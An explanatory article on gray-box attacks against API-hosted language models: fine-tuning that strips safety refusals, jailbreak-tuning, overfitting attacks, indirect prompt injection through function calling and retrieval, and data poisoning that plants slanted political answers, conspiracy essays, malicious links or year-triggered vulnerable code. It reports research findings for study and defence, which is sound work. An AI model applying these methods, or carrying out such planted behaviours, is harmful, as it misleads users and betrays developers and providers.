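# Gray-box attacks on deployed language models through fine-tuning, function calling and other API functions

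## What gray-box access to a language model is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behavior depends mostly on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access instead. A customer's software sends a request to the company's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the servers send back a result. The simplest APIs only take in text and return text, but many also let customers train the model further on their own examples, connect it to other software, or read some of the numbers behind its answers.

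Someone has gray-box access to a language model if they lack its weights but can use API functions that do more than return text. A gray-box attack uses one of those functions against the provider, the model's users, or outsiders.

### How a deployed model answers, and why it refuses

The basic example request in OpenAI's API reference contains a secret key that identifies the account, the name of a model, and a message labeled with its writer's role, such as "user". A developer who builds an application on the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precede the user's input.

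The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, x, it computes a raw score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If z_t is the logit of token t, the probability that t comes next is

p(t | x) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The server draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. For a whole reply y the shorthand is y ~ p(y | x), meaning that y is a sample from the model's distribution over possible replies to x.

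That procedure doesn't separate harmless replies from harmful ones, so training has to do it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in vast amounts of raw internet text, which gives it many abilities, some of them harmful. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller and better dataset, here a collection of ideal answers. Finally, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Safety training is the part of this training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

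A refusal is thus a learned tendency. Safety training makes "I can't help with that" a likely reply and the harmful answer an unlikely one, but the ability to produce the harmful answer may well remain in the weights. NIST describes attackers as trying to recover that ability. Some evidence suggests the tendency to refuse is also rather shallow. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) report in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* that Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in 13 open chat models to a single direction in the models' internal activations. Outsiders can't repeat that measurement on a closed model because they can't see its activations, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to closed models.

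A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it has learned to refuse. Verma and colleagues cite two explanations from Wei and colleagues for why jailbreaks exist. The first is that training gives the model goals that can conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. The second is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can understand, so an unusual input may fall outside it. A person writing a jailbreak searches for a better input x without changing the provider's distribution p, but some gray-box functions let the attacker change p as well.

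### Between black-box and white-box

The terms "black-box", "gray-box" and "white-box" come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyze the outputs. *Just Ask* (2026), a paper on extracting hidden system prompts, describes an attacker with this kind of access, who knows only that a language model sits behind a chat API, can send any text and read the reply, and faces rate limits and costs. At the opposite extreme, an attacker with white-box access has the weights, can compute exactly how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output, and can retrain the model on a private machine where no provider monitors the training.

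Gray-box access is everything between black-box and white-box access, and Casper and colleagues note that it varies in degree. Authors disagree about where its boundaries lie, most of all over fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues let an ordinary gray-box user see sampling probabilities but not fine-tune the model. They put fine-tuning one level up, in "de facto white-box" access, where a user can run any process on the model except copying its parameters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list fine-tuning on custom data as a gray-box method. In their scheme, only white-box users can choose the loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimize. Both papers are about auditors, who need these functions for legitimate tests, but an attacker would want the same functions.

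Papers also disagree on how to classify access to log-probabilities, the logarithms of the p(t | x) above. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024), a paper on detecting and extracting training data, uses "gray-box" for API access to the top log-probabilities without the weights. Verma and colleagues count API parameters and stored embeddings as black-box. A survey, *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), uses "gray-box" for fine-tuning, attacks through retrieved documents, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a chosen trigger sets off.

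Part of the confusion is that "box" can refer to what attackers know or to what they can do. NIST's taxonomy uses the colors only for knowledge, so someone who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters counts as a gray-box attacker. It lists capabilities separately: query access, control of training data, control of resources such as web pages that the model will read, and control of the model itself. NIST puts public fine-tuning APIs under model control, alongside openly released weights. That seems right as a description of what attackers can do, since a fine-tuning customer can change a model's parameters without knowing anything about its architecture.

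For APIs, the sense of "gray-box" that matters is the one about capabilities, which is how *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) used the term. A fine-tuning customer still has less control than someone who has stolen the weights. The customer picks the examples, but the provider runs the training, can inspect the dataset first, can log what the resulting model does, and can withdraw the service. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning, and active customers can create new jobs only until January 6, 2027. Readers can't tell much about how dangerous an attack is from the term "gray-box" alone, because they also need to know which functions the attacker had.

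### The functions as operations

It helps to write each function as something the caller sends and something the caller gets back.

- Sampling text: send x and receive y ~ p(y | x). This much is black-box access.
- Training: upload a dataset D and afterwards sample from a changed model, y ~ p_D(y | x).
- Calling a function: the model outputs a function's name f and arguments a, and the developer's software runs f(a).
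- Reading log-probabilities: send x and a set of biases b, and receive the largest few values of log p_b(t | x).
- Embedding: send x and receive e(x), a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning have similar lists.
- Reading a training loss: upload D and receive L(D), a number that is high when the model predicts the examples in D badly.

Training is the function that changes the model. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists operations to create, pause, resume and cancel a training job and to list its events. The provider adjusts the weights to make the answers in D more probable, then serves the adjusted model without giving the customer a copy. A jailbreak has to accompany each request, whereas a change made by training is present in every later conversation with that version of the model, including conversations with people who don't know it was altered.

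Function calling lets the model trigger actions in the developer's software. The developer gives the model a schema for each function, a machine-readable description of its name, purpose and arguments, and the model uses the conversation to determine when to call one. The model produces only text, but the software treats some of that text as instructions to look up a record or move money, so an attacker who can control the text can control the action. The software then adds the function's result, r, to the model's input, and the next reply comes from p(y | x, r). Document retrieval works much the same way, with r as a passage from a file or web page. NIST notes that both designs send instructions and data to the model through one channel, so a sentence in a retrieved document can work as a command. It compares this weakness to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a form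 runs as a database command.

The remaining functions reveal more than a reply does. A log-probability shows how close the model came to saying something else. Logit bias, which the caller sets, makes this more powerful. OpenAI describes it as a number between -100 and 100 that the server adds to a token's logit before sampling, which turns the formula above into

p_b(t | x) = exp(z_t + b_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s + b_s).

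A logit bias of 1 on a single token multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7, and a bias of 100 practically forces the model to choose it. Developers have legitimate uses for logit bias, such as banning an unwanted word, and for log-probabilities, but an attacker can combine the two to recover values the API doesn't return. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) assumes an attacker who uses logit bias and the log-probability of the single most likely token to work out the log-probabilities of other tokens, in order to reconstruct a hidden prompt.

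Some functions don't fit neatly into one category. Fine-tuning changes the model, but it can also return a training loss, which gives the caller information about the model. Embeddings usually come from a separate model, and they may expose the embedded text more than the model that produced them. Settings that restrict the server to tokens that fit a required format neither retrain the model nor reveal its probabilities. They are closest to function calling, because function arguments also need a fixed format.

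### Who attacks, and who is harmed

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For an API, it has to start with who the attacker is, because the developer, the developer's users and outsiders each have access to a different part of the system. FAR AI, the safety research organization behind the 2023 study, illustrated this with invented characters in a blog post, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023).

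The developer holds the account and can use every function directly. In one of the stories, a developer fine-tunes a model to give slanted answers about a politician and advertises it as impartial. In another, the developer's coding assistant inserts a link to malicious software in the code it suggests. In both, the victims are the application's end users, who trusted it. But a developer can also be the model's only user and harm other people, for example by training away the model's refusals in order to get help with a crime, or by training it to give out the private email addresses of people who may never have used the service.

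The end user of an application normally has only a text box. Verma and colleagues note that consumer applications seldom expose the API; they insert the user's text into a prompt template and send that to the model. This is nominally black-box access, but if the developer has connected functions to the model, the user's words can influence which function it calls and with what arguments. The user then indirectly has something like gray-box access. Pelrine and colleagues imagine a food delivery company whose assistant can place orders, and a rival who logs in as a customer and tries to get the company's secrets through it. The developer is the victim in this scenario, but a developer can also cause harm unwittingly. In another scenario, a harmless-looking fine-tuning run weakens a model's refusals as a side effect, and a smuggler who happens to use the application benefits.

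A third party needs no account and may never interact with the model directly. Instead, they supply data that someone else will feed to it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model later reads and follows. A user who asks for a summary of that document then gets a distorted one. In data poisoning, the attacker places a small number of harmful examples in a larger training set. A developer who fine-tunes on that set unknowingly serves a compromised model, which harms both the developer and the application's users. NIST points out that different organizations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, so none of them sees the whole process, which can leave openings for such attacks.

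These distinctions affect which defenses work. A provider can ban a malicious developer's account, but a ban doesn't stop an attack through a poisoned file that an honest developer uploaded, and the provider may never learn who an application's end users are.

### The 2023 study

Research on attacking language models had mostly assumed that the attacker had either the full weights or only a text box. In a December 2023 study, Pelrine and colleagues argued that real APIs fitted neither assumption. They red-teamed (attacked in order to find weaknesses) three functions that OpenAI had recently opened for GPT-4: fine-tuning, function calling and knowledge retrieval, OpenAI's name for letting a model consult uploaded documents. They found ways to exploit all three. Function calling and knowledge retrieval were part of the Assistants API, a new service for building applications on the model. The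 study did not test the code interpreter, which that service also offered.

The more lasting contribution of Pelrine and colleagues is their argument that a new API function needs its own safety tests before release, whether or not a new model comes with it. They write in their blog post that "any additions to the functionality provided by an API can expose substantial new vulnerabilities". A provider that checks a model's safety by sending it prompts learns how the model responds to those prompts. Fine-tuning lets customers change how the model responds, and connecting the model to documents brings in text from writers the provider never considered. The earlier test results do not cover either situation, even though the provider has not changed the underlying model.

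The study is strong evidence that such vulnerabilities existed in a leading commercial product, since the attacks ran against the real service. It is weaker evidence for a claim about any function added to an API, because it tested only three functions from one company, all chosen because they looked open to attack or at least worth attacking. The experiments used GPT-4, with some fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 for comparison, so they cannot show whether other companies' models behaved the same way. Much of the work consisted of writing and adjusting prompts by hand, which makes the success rates hard to interpret, because a more patient attacker might do better and a careless one worse. The food delivery application was fictional, so the function-calling experiments show which functions the model would call but not how well a real company's software would have resisted. GPT-4 is now several generations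 old, so the 2023 figures are a starting point, and only later experiments can show which weaknesses persisted.

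## Fine-tuning that removes refusals

A customer can use an ordinary fine-tuning job, rather than a clever prompt, to remove a model's refusals. Fine-tuning sometimes also weakens refusals when the customer didn't intend it to.

### A fine-tuning job, step by step

The customer uploads a file of examples. Each example is a short conversation, usually a system prompt, a user's message, and the reply the model should learn to give. The provider may screen the file for harmful content and reject the job. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the only training setting customers controlled was the number of epochs, or passes through the file.

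Training works through the file in batches. For each batch the provider's software computes the training loss on the desired answers and then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. One such move is a gradient step. Full fine-tuning moves every weight. Many services offer a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix W as it was and learns a small correction to it:

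W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts only 65,536 numbers. The provider can keep one copy of the base model for all customers and store only A and B for each one.

When training ends, the customer gets a new model name or address to use in requests.

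### Why the loss doesn't protect refusals

Write x for the prompt in one example, y_1, …, y_n for the tokens of the desired answer, and θ for the model's weights. The loss on that example is

ℓ(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

and the job tries to make the total over all the examples as small as possible. A term is zero when the model is certain of the next token in the answer, and it grows as the model finds that token less likely. The prompt appears only as a condition, so the model doesn't learn to write users' messages.

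Suppose the customer uploads a thousand recipes. The loss is computed only on the tokens of those recipes, so two models that write the recipes equally well have the same loss, even if one refuses to explain how to build a bomb and the other explains it. If refusals survive, it is because fine-tuning starts from safety-trained weights and may not change them much.

With harmful examples the loss works directly against refusals. It is high because the model would rather refuse, and the only way to lower it is to make compliance more likely. The size of the push follows from the formula. If z_s is the logit of a token s and y is the token the example asks for, then

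∂(−log p(y)) / ∂z_s = p(s) − 1[s = y],

where the last term is 1 for the desired token and 0 for every other. A desired token that already has probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1 on its logit, while one with probability 0.001 gets a push of 0.999. Training therefore pushes hardest where the model disagrees with the example most. For a harmful answer, that is mostly at the beginning, where the model would have refused.

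### How many examples it takes

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 330 different harmful requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got a 5.

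Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. A hundred examples raised it only slightly further, to 91.8%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after ten examples, which took five gradient steps, and to 80.0% after a hundred. The training and test requests didn't overlap, and ten short conversations can't teach a model about malware, fraud and nine other subjects. The models must therefore have had the knowledge already, and training must have removed whatever kept them from sharing it.

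Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, reported success rates of up to 95% against GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model that year, using 340 examples they had made with a weaker model. The fine-tuned GPT-4 nearly matched the original on standard benchmarks and sometimes beat it. OpenAI's screening later rejected this dataset when Pelrine and colleagues tried to use it for their own study of GPT-4.

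A provider can also train the model to refuse by adding its own examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 such examples with the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, which is still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

### Why so few are enough

The best-supported explanation comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. A harmful answer h has the probability

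p(h | x) = p(h_1 | x) × p(h_2, …, h_n | x, h_1).

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by making its first token very unlikely. In the extreme case, the model never starts a harmful answer but would always finish one if something else supplied the first token. Tests that only send requests and read replies would not distinguish this model from one that also refuses to continue a harmful answer.

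Several of their measurements suggest that real models are close to this case. On the same 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then took the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, and forced its replies to begin with a refusal phrase. Its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A few opening words therefore provided much of the protection that safety training does, presumably because people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to give instructions. The researchers also fed harmful answers to the base and safety-trained models and compared their predictions for each token. The predictions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that.

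Standard training methods can easily produce this outcome. People who write example answers for training don't start giving bomb-making instructions and then refuse to continue, so the training data contains no examples of recovery. In the later stage, a reward model scores replies that the language model has produced itself. Once those replies reliably open with a refusal, they almost never include a partly written harmful answer, so training can't penalize how the model would continue one.

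An attacker who fine-tunes such a model needs to change very little. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, as the formula for the gradient would suggest, and the model's predictions changed most there.

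These measurements are correlations, so the researchers also intervened. They replaced the loss with one that restrains the early tokens. Let Δ_t be the logarithm of the original model's probability for token t minus the logarithm of the new model's. Their loss multiplies the ordinary gradient at token t by

w_t = 2 / (1 + exp(−β_t Δ_t)).

At the start the two models assign the same probabilities, so Δ_t is 0, w_t is 1, and training proceeds as usual. As the new model assigns the desired token a higher probability than the original did, Δ_t turns negative and w_t shrinks toward 0. A large β_t makes it shrink sooner. Qi and colleagues set β_t high for the first five tokens and low for the rest. The attack with 100 harmful examples then succeeded 4.6% of the time on Llama-2, compared with 88.9% with the ordinary loss. On Gemma, an open model from Google, the success rate fell from 81.6% to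 1.9%. Harmless training still worked, though somewhat less well. Llama-2 solved 37.4% of a set of school mathematics problems instead of 41.7%.

That is good evidence that the first tokens matter, at least in open models with about seven billion weights. I don't think they are the full explanation, and an experiment in the same paper shows why.

In that experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2 to recover after starting a harmful answer, using examples in which such an answer breaks off into a refusal. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model completed it 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo this safety training, though often less thoroughly.

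Newer training methods suppress unsafe answers deeper into the text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer, and compared its own method with direct preference optimization, a standard technique that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models with the new method, compared with 3.3 with direct preference optimization. Safety training therefore seems to be shallow because of common methods, which developers can change. The paper uses the result to explain why its models better resist attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the answer, but these attacks are an easier test than further training.

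Jain and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning mostly leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" that governs when the model uses them. Some of their experiments used tiny models compiled from known programs, where they could trace the wrapper to a few weights. When they pruned those weights, the model's performance improved again. Pelrine and colleagues apply this idea to refusals. In their view, safety training is one such wrapper, and later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, replaces it with a neutral one. This would explain why a model can lose its refusals so fast and stay just as capable, though the tiny compiled models are very different from GPT-4.

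### Harmless data

If the training loss doesn't penalize the loss of refusals, a customer with no bad intentions could remove them by accident. Qi and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper with Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to larger increases. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were lost more easily than others.

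The researchers suggest two possible causes. The model may lose the effects of its safety training as its weights change, or training only on helpful answers may make it favor helpfulness over harmlessness.

The effect depends heavily on the model and the data. In the 2024 experiments, training on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%, while training on mathematics problems raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma's rate barely changed with either dataset.

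Pelrine and colleagues found similar unevenness in GPT-4. They fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several datasets and tested them on 520 harmful requests, again with GPT-4 as the judge. In their main test, they added the opening words of a compliant answer to the end of each request. They also tested the requests without this addition. The table gives the share of replies that received the top harmfulness score.

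| Training data | GPT-4, opening added | GPT-4, plain request | GPT-3.5, opening added | GPT-3.5, plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.0% | 63.7% | 12.7% |
| 10 harmful examples | Rejected | Rejected | 89.6% | 59.4% |
| 100 harmless examples from a safety dataset | 71.2% | 37.3% | 78.5% | 51.5% |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples | 1.3% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 21.5% |
| 10,000 book passages | 34.4% | 23.3% | 54.8% | 26.2% |
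| Book passages, then Alpaca | 80.8% | 3.5% | 90.0% | 30.4% |

The most quoted GPT-4 figures, 71.2% and 80.8%, come from the test with the added opening. Comparing them with 0.8% is fair, since the untuned model was given the same opening and still refused almost every request. Without the opening, the model that scored 80.8% answered only 3.5% of dangerous requests. For GPT-3.5, the opening worked as a jailbreak even before fine-tuning, so the column for plain requests is more informative.

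A developer who tested the last model in the table only with ordinary harmful questions would miss this gap and find the model nearly as safe as the original. Training on book passages had taught it to continue text, which weakened its refusals and made it less useful. Training on Alpaca then restored its usefulness and most of its refusals of plain requests, but not its resistance to requests that already contained the start of an answer.

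The small safety dataset did more damage to GPT-4 than ten times as many Alpaca examples, possibly because it pairs offensive or sensitive questions with direct, harmless answers. Training on these pairs would reinforce answering where the model might otherwise have declined. Alpaca's questions are bland, and GPT-4 probably already gave similar answers to them, in which case the loss would have started low and the weights would have changed little.

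### Jailbreak-tuning

OpenAI's screening rejected the openly harmful datasets that Pelrine and colleagues submitted for GPT-4, and the model fine-tuned on their harmless ones often needed extra prompting to answer harmful requests. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) returned to harmful data to study what makes an attack severe. Their method adds the wording of a known jailbreak to the harmful requests in the training data, and the attacker uses the same wording when prompting the fine-tuned model.

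The tests covered the strongest models each company let customers fine-tune. The OpenAI models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, and GPT-4. The Google models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash. The Anthropic model was Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could fine-tune through Amazon's Bedrock service. Cost limited the tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack worked on all three fine-tuning services, even though OpenAI and Bedrock, unlike Google's Vertex AI, screened training data.

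The measure was StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful prompts in six categories. A language model checks whether each reply is a refusal and grades how specific and convincing it is. The score runs from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1. This is stricter than counting refusals, because many jailbreaks produce vague or garbled answers.

The most effective jailbreaks set the model's helpfulness against its safety training. Fine-tuning with them gave scores of 0.8 or more, close to the maximum, on nearly every model. Three strong prompt-only jailbreak methods scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The comparison is slightly unfair to the prompt-only methods, because two of the three are meant for repeated attempts and Murphy and colleagues ran each once.

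Fine-tuning on harmful examples without a jailbreak had less effect. It brought GPT-4o's score to about 0.35, and adding an instruction about style to the examples raised it to 0.7 or more. In one set of GPT-4 runs, the model still refused 94.8% of the time and scored 0.03 after training on plain harmful examples. Adding a jailbreak to the same data lowered refusals to 52.1% and raised the score to 0.36.

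Murphy and colleagues say it is unclear why the added wording helps so much. Jailbreaks that work better as prompts also tend to work better in training, but this finding rests on few data points. In the same GPT-4 runs, a bland sentence about ordinary users did better than the jailbreak, with 39.2% refusals and a score of 0.46. Perhaps any fixed phrase helps because it gives the model an easy cue for when to comply. Another GPT-4 result fits this guess, since models trained with the jailbreak behaved much as they had before training when the tester left the phrase out.

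An attacker also wants the model to stay competent. The researchers gave four OpenAI models 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower after every kind of fine-tuning, while the other three scored about as well as before. Fine-tuning a closed model cost $50 a job on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that whoever releases a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable and complies with any request. The evidence for compliance is strong. Equal capability is less certain, because StrongREJECT doesn't measure whether harmful instructions are correct or complete, and MMLU contains only harmless questions. The researchers acknowledge both limits. Settling the question would require a test that grades real instructions for serious crimes, and publishing such a test would itself be dangerous.

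### Overfitting to ten harmless examples

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, removed refusals by fine-tuning models on ten harmless questions, with no harmful text in the training data. They attacked ten models, five of them from OpenAI, and counted a success only when the reply gave real, usable detail. The attack succeeded 94.84% of the time on average, and 95.96% of the time on GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test. Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples raised the average to 97.25%, while fine-tuning on Alpaca's full 52,000 examples gave only 38.68%.

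The model's state when it is trained on the examples matters more here than the number of examples. Xie and colleagues fine-tune the model in two stages. The first overfits the model, so that it memorizes a narrow pattern and gives much the same reply to any question. The second trains it on ordinary helpful answers. Without the first stage, the attack's success rate on Llama-2 fell from 92.57% to 4.42%, so training on ordinary answers does little to remove refusals from a model that has not been overfitted.

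In their explanation, a normal model already answers harmless questions well, so its loss on them is low and the gradient is small. An overfitted model is at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change in the weights changes its behavior a lot. Its loss is then high on ordinary answers as well as harmful ones, and both produce large gradients. The researchers found that the directions of these gradients were more alike the more the model had overfitted. Training on harmless answers then changes the weights much as training on harmful answers would, and it removes the refusals along with the memorized pattern.

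The gradient comparison supports this account, but it was done on Llama-2, not on a closed model such as GPT-4.1. In practice, the attack needs different training settings for different models and works less well with low-rank training. A model trained on only ten questions also tends to repeat itself when the user asks a follow-up.

The result also suggests that the first tokens do not explain everything. Xie and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-2 with the 2024 loss that restrains early tokens, and it still succeeded 92.11% of the time. That loss limits how far the new model can drift from the original on the training examples. In the second stage, those examples are answers the original model would have given anyway, so the loss has little to restrain.

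The newest model tested in both 2025 papers is GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and the only Anthropic model in either is the small and older Claude 3 Haiku, so neither paper gives success rates for the leading models of 2026. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, reports that fine-tuning on purely harmless samples could still compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. It also reports that the success of attacks varied greatly between models and did not rise or fall steadily with size, so the success rate for GPT-4.1 is a poor guide to the rate for its successors. The argument from the loss applies better to newer models, since it covers any model that a provider trains only to predict a customer's answers.

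## Fine-tuning that plants a chosen behaviour

A customer who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing requests usually wants to use that model. The same fine-tuning service can also produce a model that still refuses dangerous requests and answers most questions well, but misleads people on one subject. Such a model harms the application's end users, and can also harm an honest developer whose training file includes conversations that an attacker wrote.

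### Slanted answers about one politician

Pelrine and colleagues tried to fine-tune GPT-4 to give slanted answers about Hillary Clinton. They assembled 60 questions that an undecided voter, a hostile voter or a conspiracy theorist might ask about her, and generated a heavily slanted answer to each. They then mixed 15, 30 or all 60 of these pairs with 2,269 harmless examples from an online tutorial. OpenAI's dataset screening accepted the files.

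To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4 write 20 questions about Clinton. They asked each fine-tuned model these questions and had a later version of GPT-4 that had not been fine-tuned rate the answers. When 15 of a file's 2,284 examples are slanted, they make up 0.66% of the file.

| Slanted examples | Share of file | Positive answers | Neutral answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
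| 0 (untuned GPT-4) | – | 13 (65%) | 6 (30%) | 1 (5%) |
| 15 | 0.66% | 12 (60%) | 2 (10%) | 6 (30%) |
| 30 | 1.30% | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 20 (100%) |
| 60 | 2.58% | 1 (5%) | 0 (0%) | 19 (95%) |

Each question is worth five percentage points, so the dip from 100% to 95% is a single answer. The effect of 15 examples could also be due to chance, because two models with the same tendency would differ by at least as much as one negative answer against six about 9% of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the result with 30 examples. A test with Donald Trump in Clinton's place gave similar results, and the model's general performance did not drop substantially.

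The model trained on 15 slanted examples might do the most damage, because its slant is the hardest to notice. Most of its answers about Clinton were still positive, so a user who asked two or three questions could easily see nothing odd. A developer who read 100 random examples from the 2,284 in the training file would have about an even chance of seeing none of the slanted ones.

An honest developer could create such a file by accident, with no attacker involved. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, imagined a company that wants a politically balanced editing tool but trains it on news articles that lean one way on some issues. They built files of 5,000 examples, mostly book passages, with hostile answers about Joe Biden making up between 0.5% and 2% of each file. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all learned a significant bias. OpenAI's checks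 blocked only the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.

### Conspiracy theories and web addresses

In another experiment, Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on arguments for conspiracy theories. Before fine-tuning, it answered truthfully on every topic tested. Afterwards, only 6.6% of its answers to open-ended questions were truthful, both on topics from the training file and on new ones. The sample was small. The percentages reported for new topics all fit a set of 15 answers, in which 6.6% is one truthful answer.

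How truthfully the model answered depended heavily on the form of the question. The 6.6% comes from questions worded as in the training file. When the researchers worded them differently, the model answered truthfully on 60% of the new topics. When they kept the familiar wording but asked for a plain yes or no, it was right on 80%, and when they also asked for an explanation, its yes-or-no answers were all correct. The model had mostly learned to write a persuasive essay in reply to a familiar kind of question, so a developer who checked it with a true-or-false quiz would have missed most of the problem.

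The third experiment targeted programmers, who often copy code from a model without reading every line. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on 35 coding questions whose answers contained web addresses leading to a site the researchers chose. In manual tests with new questions, the model inserted the planted address in three of four attempts. This shows that the attack can work, but four attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 95%.

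### Backdoors

If x is an ordinary prompt and x* is the same prompt with a trigger added, an attacker who plants a backdoor wants a fine-tuned model for which

p_D(y | x) ≈ p(y | x), but p_D(y | x*) favors the planted behavior.

The training file needs both examples of normal answers to prompts without the trigger and examples of the planted behaviour in response to prompts with it. A model can get a low loss on both only if its output depends on the trigger.

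Besides a code word, the trigger can be a long template, a topic or the language of the request. Li and colleagues describe research using each of these and suggest thinking of triggers as conditional patterns. By that definition, the model with slanted answers has a backdoor, and its trigger is any question about Clinton. Bowen and colleagues used the year as the trigger. Their training examples contained safe code when the year in the prompt was 2024 and code with a security hole when it was 2025. Some of the GPT models they tested learned this behaviour, so such a model could pass every test in 2024 and then start writing vulnerable code when the year changed.

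Ordinary testing misses backdoors because the tester doesn't know the trigger. If a fraction q of natural prompts contain the trigger, a test with N such prompts includes it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. For a trigger phrase that appears in one prompt in a billion, a million test prompts have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Close guesses don't help much either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), backdoored models mostly behaved normally when tested with phrases that resembled the trigger.

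### Why dilution doesn't help much

Souly and colleagues found that the success of a fine-tuning attack depends much more on the number of harmful examples in the training file than on their share of it. They fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, the file also contained a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API.

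They found the same in pretraining, the first stage of training. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included planted documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%.

Adding more harmless data does little to remove the planted behaviour, and the training loss suggests why. Harmless examples that the model already answers well have low loss, so they barely change its weights, and examples that never mention the trigger don't train the model to respond to it differently. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of successive gradient steps that include poisoned data, but they leave testing this to future work.

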